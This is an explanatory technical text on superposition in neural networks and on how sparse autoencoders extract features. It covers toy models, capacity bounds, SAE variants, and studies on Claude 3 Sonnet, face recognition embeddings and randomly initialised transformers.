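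The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. If the directions for glasses and beards are opposite, a photograph with glasses gives a negative reading for the beard, and the ReLU turns that into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. The bias shrinks the real signals too, but longer weight vectors can make up for that.

### Three features in two dimensions

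Suppose glasses, a beard and a hat are each either present (1) or absent (0), independently and with the same probability p. A layer with two dimensions can store them along (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. This is also how neural collapse arranges three classes. The dot product of any two directions is −½, so with b = 0 the output for glasses is

ReLU(glasses − ½ beard − ½ hat).

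| Present | Readings before ReLU | Output | Squared error | Probability of this many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)³ |
| Glasses | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3p(1 − p)² |
| Glasses and beard | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | 3p²(1 − p) |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | p³ |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the expected squared error is ½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

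Without superposition, the layer would give glasses and beards a neuron each and always output the average, p, for hats. Its expected error would be the variance of the hat feature, p(1 − p). Superposition has the lower error when 1.5p + 1.5p² < 1 − p, which is true when p < 1/3.

A mixed arrangement uses one neuron only for hats and represents glasses and beards as opposite directions on the other. It fails only when a person has both glasses and a beard, and its expected error is 2p².

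| p | Triangle | Hat alone, other two opposite | Two kept, hat guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Of these three options, the triangle is best when p is below 1/3 and the arrangement without superposition is best when p is above 1/3, so the best directions change abruptly at that point. A trained network can also adjust its biases and the lengths of its directions, so it may switch at a different value of p.

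The threshold depends on how important each feature is. With p = 0.2 and importance 1 for glasses and beards, the triangle has a lower loss than guessing only if the importance of hats is above about 0.35. Below that, interference from hats adds more to the loss than representing hats removes.

The half-strength outputs are a fault of the decoder, not the storage. When glasses and a beard are present, h is (½, √3/2), and no other combination of the three features produces that vector. A decoder that rounded every output above ¼ up to 1 would get all cases with one or two features right. When all three features are present, h is (0, 0), the same as when none are, so no decoder can tell these cases apart.

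### Abrupt changes and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in trained networks. They gave a network one dimension for two features and varied how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. The network could represent only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. As sparsity and importance changed, a different one of these solutions became the best, and the best weights jumped.

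Tom McGrath of DeepMind, whose comment appears with the paper, exactly solved a version without biases and found a fourth solution. It occurs when both features are common and important. Both weights are then about 0.71, so the network outputs the average of the two features in place of each one. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are gradual.

To describe larger cases, Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that feature i receives:

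Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself. For the triangle it is 1 + ¼ + ¼, so each feature receives 2/3 of a dimension, and the three shares add up to two. When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
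|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can contain many such shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, so features interfere only within their own shape. During training, features jumped from one share of a dimension to another, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

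The shapes become distorted when the features are unequal. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features arranged in a pentagon rarer, its neighbours moved closer to it. Once that feature was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

Features that tend to occur together, such as a beard and a moustache, were represented at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was less. When there was room for only one, the network stored their sum, as PCA would. Features that rarely occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

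Superposition also made the toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Each output depends slightly on many features besides its own, so an attacker can change many of them a little, each in the direction that moves the output most. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Teams at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. Redwood also found that the conditions for superposition look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are at least partly specific to their model.

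### How many features fit

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, overlaps can be much smaller than the triangle's ½. The number of directions whose overlaps stay within any fixed tolerance can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions (see the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

There is still a minimum amount of overlap. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions. The matrix WᵀW holds all their dot products, with ones on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, and n of those entries are the ones on the diagonal. The squared overlaps therefore add up to at least n²/m − n. Dividing by the n(n − 1) overlaps and taking the square root gives a minimum for the largest one, called the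 Welch bound:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For three directions in two dimensions, the lower bound on the largest overlap between any two is ½, so no arrangement does better than the triangle. In 512 dimensions, the bound is 0.043 for 10,000 directions and only 0.044 for a million. Real arrangements can overlap more than this.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. With 20 active features of strength 1, each overlapping a given direction by 0.044, the total interference is typically about 0.2 if the signs of the overlaps are random. If every overlap has the same sign, the total is 0.88, almost as large as a real signal of strength 1.

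*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves when, for on/off features, the toy model's output is nonzero for exactly the active features. If the feature directions are well spread across m dimensions, this works for every set of up to roughly √m active features. If the active features are picked at random from n features, it works with high probability for up to the order of m/log n of them. Quadrupling the number of dimensions therefore only doubles the number of active features that is guaranteed to work, but about quadruples the number that typically works.

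ArcFace, which learns face embeddings, has far more person vectors than dimensions in its final layer. Each photograph shows only one person, so interference from several identities can't add up.

How many dimensions a layer needs also depends on the decoder. Let n be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within a set error. They also proved that, for a limited range of k, no linear decoder can work with far fewer dimensions.

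Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, needs only on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, so doubling k roughly doubles the requirement instead of quadrupling it. Decoding takes more computation, because the decoder must search among all the lists x for which Wx = h and find the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, the same sum that sparse coding penalizes. The directions must also satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which means that W roughly preserves the length of every sparse list. Suitable random directions satisfy it. The triangle fails for k = 3, because it maps (1, 1, 1) to zero.

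These formulas let a layer hold exponentially many features if k stays fixed as features are added. If every feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, k grows in proportion to n. Elhage and colleagues showed that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to m, to at most about 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, ignoring constant factors. This limit is about 22 for p = 0.01 and 145 for p = 0.001.

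Superposition is a form of compression that works because sparse inputs contain little information. Recording which 10 of 10,000 features are active takes about 111 bits, while recording 10,000 independent fair coin flips takes 10,000 bits.

The choice of decoder also matters for probes. Suppose a layer has one dimension, which stores the value of a glasses feature minus the value of a beard feature, and each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe for glasses explains half of the variance in that feature, however small p is. A ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or about 95% when p = 0.05. A linear probe's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

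### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature only requires that a later step can read it back. A network also has to use a limited number of neurons to compute new features from old ones.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value normally takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, as in the uneven-lighting example, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between features.

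A smaller example shows how this sharing limits interference. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and feeds the output for A with weight ½ and the output for B with weight 2.

- If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds the correct 1 to A's output but also 4 to B's output, which should be 0.
- If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½. It adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's.

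Another neuron responds to A and strongly reduces B's output. The total for B becomes negative, so the final ReLU sets it to zero, and only the error of ¼ is left. With equal weights, each feature would have added 1 to the other's output.

In theory, a layer needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of N "and" functions, such as "glasses and beard". Specifying the order of N outputs takes about N log N bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, m neurons in each and limited precision has about m² bits of weights, so it needs at least about √(N log N) neurons per layer. Ignoring constant factors, a million such outputs need about 20 dimensions to store but about 4,500 neurons to compute. The limit applies to a design that must handle every such list,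 so a particular list may need fewer neurons.

Hänni and colleagues gave a construction in which each neuron helps compute many "and" functions. Each neuron receives a random subset of the on/off features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of them are active. The average of the neurons that receive both "glasses" and "beard" then indicates whether both are active. The method works for large enough networks, but the formula for the width includes the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of features. For a million features, that factor is about 25 billion. Random networks also make all such "and" functions approximately readable, so a successful probe for "glasses and beard" does not show that training created the feature.

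Whether training produces computation in superposition is a separate question. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) for 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than a network could achieve by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that features shared neurons. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a connection that carried the input past the neurons. The connection mixed other features into the target values, and the network lowered its loss by fitting this mixture. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

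*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed that connection and changed the loss. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 approximately and about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

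The exponent in the loss affects whether ignoring one of two features or sharing between both gives a lower loss. Ignoring one gives errors of 0 and 1, while sharing might give errors of 0.8 on both. The squares add up to 1 and 1.28, so squared error favours ignoring one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing.

The researchers also worked out how the network does this. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output weights identify the feature from its set. When the researchers moved the activations caused by one feature onto the neurons of another, the strongest output was always the one for the other feature. They then rebuilt the network using only its sets and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a set, one for neurons outside it and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's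 loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while a network that computes only half of the functions has 28 times the trained network's loss.

This is good evidence that 50 neurons compute 100 functions, but the outputs are approximate. According to Shi and colleagues, the output rises on average by only about 0.81 for each unit of input, because smaller outputs also reduce the interference on inactive features.

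Deeper networks would also have to stop such errors from building up across layers, and some constructions include correction layers to do this. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found signs of such correction when they perturbed large language models.

### From toy models to large networks

The theory assumes that features are sparse and that each has a single direction. Many results also assume that features are independent. Glasses may be a sparse feature in photographs of faces, but lighting is not, because every photograph has some. Based on the toy model, an important feature that is always active should get its own dimension.

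Some evidence supports the assumption that features correspond to directions. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Neel Nanda described a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes had failed to find whether each square was black or white. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, suggested that the model might use different features that are linear. Nanda then found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "the opponent's" instead. Changing the model's internal representation of the board along those directions also changed which moves it made.

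Other evidence suggests that some features take up more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. But correlated features that each have one direction can also form a circle when a network compresses them, so researchers disagree about whether the circle is a single feature.

With sparse, linear features, there may be a natural choice of dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are exact sums of at most K active features and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It shows that, under those assumptions, a dictionary with even one direction fewer must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs to rebuild every activation vector. This result does not establish whether a real network meets the assumptions.

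Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The examples here apply their scale to a face network.

| Claim | Example of evidence for a "glasses" feature |
|---|---|
| The activations contain it | Some decoder predicts glasses better than a guess made without the activations |
| A given kind of decoder can read it | A linear probe reads it to within a stated error |
| A method has found its direction | The direction matches the one the network uses for glasses |
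| A reconstruction can replace the activations | The network recognises people as well as before |
| It affects behaviour | Removing it changes the output in the way the explanation claims |
| The explanation predicts new cases | It correctly predicts the effect of edits it was not fitted to |

Researchers can test every level in a toy model because they chose the features and can read the directions from the weights, but in a large network they have to estimate both. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the shapes and the jumps during training would.

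Shi and colleagues found no study that lists the features of a trained network's layer and shows that a specified type of decoder can read more of them than the layer has dimensions. Finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things is not enough to show this, because such neurons can also arise in a layer with more dimensions than features.

Liu, Liu and Gore found indirect evidence for superposition by studying how a model's loss falls as its layers get wider. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and in a toy model with many overlapping features, the loss also falls as 1/m. In openly available language models, they found that the loss falls roughly as 1/m^0.91. They treated each token as one feature and examined only the final step, where the model scores possible next tokens, so their results do not show that earlier layers are in superposition.

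## How do sparse autoencoders extract features, and what do they find?

Researchers often estimate a trained network's feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network with one hidden layer. They train the SAE separately and leave the original network unchanged.

Unlike the autoencoders that redraw faces, an SAE has a hidden layer much wider than its input, and a rule that keeps most of it at zero does the job of the bottleneck. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training has four steps:

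1. Run many inputs through the network and save the activation vector x that one layer produces for each.
2. Encode x as F feature activations, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ), where F is much larger than the number of entries in x.
3. Decode them into a rebuilt vector, x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.
4. Adjust eᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ and b to lower the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary. The last term is the L1 penalty from sparse coding, and its factor ‖dᵢ‖ replaces the limit on the atoms' length.

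Sparse coding minimises nearly the same loss as an SAE, but it searches for the best coefficients for each input separately, while an SAE computes them in one step. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two reasons for preferring SAEs. They need little enough compute to train on billions of vectors. Their encoders also work much like the network's own MLP layers, whereas a long search might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

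### What one step can recover

In the superposition example, the directions for glasses, a beard and a hat are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. Suppose an SAE has learned these directions as its dictionary, and its encoder uses the same three vectors with no bias.

| Present | x | Feature activations | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
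| Glasses and beard | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, 0 | (¼, √3/4) |

As in the toy model, a feature active on its own comes out exactly, while two active together each come out at half strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the pair, but then glasses alone would come out at 2 instead of 1. If the two cases are equally common, a multiplier of 1.2 gives the lowest squared error. A feature on its own then comes out at 1.2, and each feature in a pair at 0.6.

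No other weights and bias get every case right either. The glasses unit computes w · x + a, which should equal 1 for glasses alone, glasses with a beard, and glasses with a hat. The vectors for the two pairs add up to the vector for glasses alone, so if w · x equals r for each pair, it equals 2r for glasses alone. All three outputs can equal 1 only if r = 0 and a = 1. But then the unit also outputs 1 for a person with no glasses, beard or hat.

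O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If two or more features may be active at once, a one-step encoder cannot always recover them, even where compressed sensing could. A search finds the answer here because the smallest non-negative coefficients that rebuild (½, √3/2) exactly are (1, 1, 0). They also found that encoders with an extra layer gave more interpretable features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

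Improving the encoder alone may not be enough, because an SAE learns its dictionary together with its encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that replacing the encoder with a search while keeping the SAE's dictionary still performed worse than sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary.

### Shrinkage and the rules that avoid it

The L1 penalty makes activations too small even when only one feature is active. If that feature is glasses, an activation of f gives the loss (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation would be 0.9 instead of 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several SAE variants are designed to avoid it. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) compare four of the five variants below in *FaceMINT*, a software library for studying face recognition networks.

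| Variant | Which features stay active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive reading | Shrinks activations, and λ needs careful tuning |
| Gated | Those that a separate selection step lets through | Less shrinkage, because L1 applies only to the selection |
| JumpReLU | Those with a reading above a threshold | Keeps the full strength of what passes |
| TopK | The k largest readings for each input | No L1 penalty, but the same k for every input |
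| BatchTopK | The B × k largest readings in a batch of B inputs | An average of k, with more for some inputs than for others |

With k = 32 and a batch of 1,000 faces, BatchTopK keeps 32,000 activations across the whole batch, so a plain face might use 20 and an unusual one 45. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a face's features would otherwise depend on which other faces were in its batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), letting the number of activations vary by input improved reconstruction at the same average sparsity, but the tests did not measure whether people could understand the features. None of these rules fixes the half-strength pair in the example, because the overlap between directions affects the readings before any rule applies.

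Another problem is dead features, which never activate. If a feature's reading is negative for every input, a small change to its weights leaves the output unchanged, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activation vectors that the SAE was rebuilding badly. The TopK SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) have an extra loss term that makes inactive features help with reconstruction. With this term, almost no features were dead (inactive for 10 million tokens) by the end of training.

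### A one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million.

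One of the researchers scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that mixes several concepts can look consistent if the rater sees only its strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The rater scored only 162 features and neurons, so the researchers also had Anthropic's language model Claude write explanations from examples and use them to predict which next tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

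One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script's share of those tokens is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so looking only at neurons would not have revealed the Arabic feature.

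An SAE learns only from activation vectors, so, like a probe, it could pick up patterns that the network ignores. Bricken and colleagues tested whether changing the features affected the model's output. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Holding a feature at a high value while the model generated text made the text match their description of that feature. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Many of this SAE's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

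Replacing the layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions tests how much of the layer the features capture. This worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the layer would have, and 5.5% as much when the SAE had 131,072 features.

Features also become narrower as the dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting. The dictionary of 512 had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three:

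- One responded mainly to letters within base64 text.
- One responded mainly to digits. A lone digit shows that the next token won't start with another digit, because the two would have formed one token.
- One responded to base64 text that decodes to ordinary readable characters.

The dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the network has many similar features with nearly parallel directions, and that a small dictionary merges them. The L1 penalty can also produce narrow features that the network doesn't have. In the glasses example, an SAE with room for a fourth direction could add (½, √3/2), meaning "glasses and beard". It could then represent that face with one activation of 1 instead of two, which halves the penalty.

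Around the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently reported similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors.

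| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Not dead | Features that the smallest SAE's "San Francisco" feature became |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Many features respond to a concept in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers trained the SAEs only on text. For four features with simple descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they had the larger model Claude 3 Opus rate how well each of about 1,000 activating passages fitted the description. Passages that strongly activated a feature fitted its description well, while weak activations often came from related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four because they were easy to check. In a fairer comparison, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random, and explanations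 written by Claude 3 Opus predicted the activity of the features significantly better than that of the neurons.

They also set features to values far outside their normal range. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in computer code had more specific effects:

- At three times its highest value, the model made up an error message for code that was correct.
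- At minus five times its highest value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

In another test, researchers activated a feature for addition while the model read a function that multiplies two numbers. Asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. These tests are good evidence that the features affect the output as their descriptions suggest. But values of three to ten times the maximum activation do not occur in normal use, so the tests show less about what the features do at ordinary strengths.

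The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept has its own feature depends on how often it appears in the training text. They estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion features that are not dead. In the abstract of the 2026 version of the paper, they say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

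### Finding a feature for "bald"

SAEs could be especially useful for face embeddings, because the individual numbers in an embedding mean little on their own. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on about 17 million face photographs, one for each of four face recognition networks. Two are convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image, and two are transformers. All four produce embeddings of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. Each SAE has 8,192 features, none of them dead, and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of 32 active per embedding.

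The SAE reconstructions have a cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 with the original embeddings, so they miss at least 31% to 41% of each embedding's squared length (1 − cos²).

Todorov and colleagues start with a concept and look for a matching feature. For "bald", they gave the picture-and-caption model CLIP three descriptions of baldness, such as "visible scalp", and three of the opposite, such as "thick hair". CLIP scored every photograph, and they kept the 1,024 highest-scoring and the 1,024 lowest-scoring ones. They then computed a selectivity for each feature:

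S = (share of the bald photographs on which it is active) − (share of the others on which it is active).

If a feature were active on 900 of the bald photographs and 20 of the others, its selectivity S would be 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86. The ten features with the highest selectivity were kept.

High selectivity does not show that a feature represents baldness, because a feature for older men could also be active on many bald heads and few heads of thick hair. So for each candidate, the method took the 10,000 photographs, each of a different person, that activated it most strongly, and discarded the feature if CLIP classed fewer than 80% of them as bald. A feature for older men would probably fail this test, because many of its strongest photographs would show men with hair. The method found a feature for baldness in all four networks, and features for other descriptions outside the usual lists of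 facial attributes.

### Adding baldness to an embedding

To make an embedding "balder", Todorov and colleagues add the feature's dictionary vector d, scaled to length 1, and then rescale the result to length 1:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖.

The edit adds d to the original embedding rather than to the SAE's reconstruction, so it keeps the part of the embedding that the SAE misses. If d is at right angles to x, the cosine between x′ and x is 1/√(1 + α²), which is 0.98 for α = 0.2, 0.93 for α = 0.4 and 0.71 for α = 1.

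Another network turned the edited embeddings back into pictures, and CLIP scored how bald the faces looked from 0 to 1, with different descriptions from those used to find the feature. At α = 0.4, the average score rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the recognition network. For four other concepts, a second, independently trained image generator gave changes in the same direction, though of different sizes, so the effect is unlikely to come from one generator. But CLIP both selected the feature and scored the result, so an error that CLIP makes with every description of baldness would go unnoticed.

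The edits hardly affected identity matching. The test used pairs of photographs from a standard face collection and a similarity threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of pairs showing different people. For each feature in the dictionary, the researchers edited one embedding in each pair with α = 1, a stronger edit than in the baldness test, and measured how often the network then missed a true match.

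| Recognition network | Missed matches, no edit | Average over all features | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, convolutional | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| CosFace, transformer | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
| ArcFace, convolutional | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

The largest increase is 0.50 percentage points, although it triples that network's error rate. The increase is small because two photographs of the same person usually score far above the threshold. If d is at right angles to both embeddings, an edit with α = 1 divides their similarity by √2, so a pair that scored 0.60 would still score 0.42. The threshold is also lenient. A system that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs would return about 124,000 false matches from a gallery of 12.4 million visa photographs. The same edits could do more harm at stricter thresholds, which leave less room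 for similarity to drop.

The usual way to change an attribute is to edit the picture and compute a new embedding. Todorov and colleagues compared their method with two such image editors, StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter. The table gives each method's largest rise in CLIP's score, followed by the similarity between the edited and original embeddings.

| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
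| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

Editing the embedding preserved identity much better than the image editors did for every concept, but it changed apparent ethnicity less. A likely reason is that ethnicity, like gender, is normally the same in every photograph of a person, so changing it also changes the identity.

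### Near-perfect reconstruction

In FaceMINT, Rot and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the embeddings of two face recognition networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. They instead chose the settings that gave near-perfect reconstruction.

| | SCOUT | FaceMINT, TopK version |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Active for one face | 32 on average | 200 (SwinFace) or 400 (AdaFace) |
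| Cosine between embedding and reconstruction | 0.77 to 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| How researchers find meanings | Search for a written description | Inspect the photographs that activate a feature |

Two examiners studied 200 features sampled from each SAE, looking at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they agreed on a description. The sample included only features active on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 photographs. Features active on more than a tenth of the photographs rarely showed any pattern, and the rarest ones activated on too few photographs to judge, unless they responded to a single person.

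Relatively few features had a clear meaning. Those that did included features for infants, baseball caps, cartoons and bindis (the dots that some South Asian women wear on the forehead). In a survey, 89 people described in their own words what each set of photographs had in common. Of these, 98% agreed with the examiners on infants and 96% on covered mouths, but only 25% on squinting and 17% on large foreheads.

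Rot and colleagues also tested five features by editing photographs. Removing beards lowered the average activation of the "older men, beards" feature from 1.67 to 0, and removing bindis lowered that feature's activation from 1.73 to 0.39. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit. The edits may have changed other features too. The number of active features fell by about one, and the researchers concluded from this that only the intended feature had switched off. But that number can stay the same while different features become active, and in a TopK SAE it is nearly constant by design.

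The embeddings suggest that much more changed. The embeddings of bearded faces have an average length of 21.8. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, as is common, removing an activation of 1.67 could turn the embedding by at most about 4°, for a cosine of 0.997. The measured cosine between the original and edited faces was 0.73, an angle of 43°. Either other features changed too, or the image editing altered more than the beard.

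The settings of a sparse autoencoder balance how much of the embedding it captures against how easy its features are to interpret. SCOUT's short code leaves out about a third of the embedding, which could include details that help tell people apart, so it is a poor basis for claims about everything an embedding contains. FaceMINT loses almost nothing, but it uses 400 features to describe one AdaFace embedding, and most of them have no clear meaning. With this many active features, near-perfect reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are real, because 512 or fewer entries from almost any large dictionary can be combined to match a 512-number embedding exactly. FaceMINT's JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace used 941 active features per face, more than there are numbers in the embedding.

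## Are extracted features the network's own units or products of the method?

Training a sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary of features, whether or not the network stores its information as sparse directions. To test whether the features belong to the network, researchers vary things such as the network's weights or the dictionary's size and check whether the features change.

### SAEs trained on random networks

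If SAE features reflect what a network has learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three kinds of random copy:

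- every weight replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place
- the model's own starting weights, saved before training began

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector for each token every time that token appeared.

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. A language model then used the description to judge whether marks in other passages were on the right tokens. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with changing token vectors scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar for the trained and random networks.

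Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text may already consist of sparse features, which a random network preserves. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a mostly zero list of feature values, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions have changed but z has not, so an SAE can still find it. The other is that random networks may make their inputs sparser. When word vectors were passed through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs from sparser activations than they needed for the inputs. The researchers found some support for both explanations and did not settle which matters more.

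A high description score can therefore come from a simple feature such as "the word *Paris*", which an SAE can find in almost any network that gives the word a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues measured how simple features were by using entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

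Trained and random networks were also easier to tell apart by their description scores when the models were small. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result for a one-layer transformer, which was easy to distinguish from a copy with shuffled weights.

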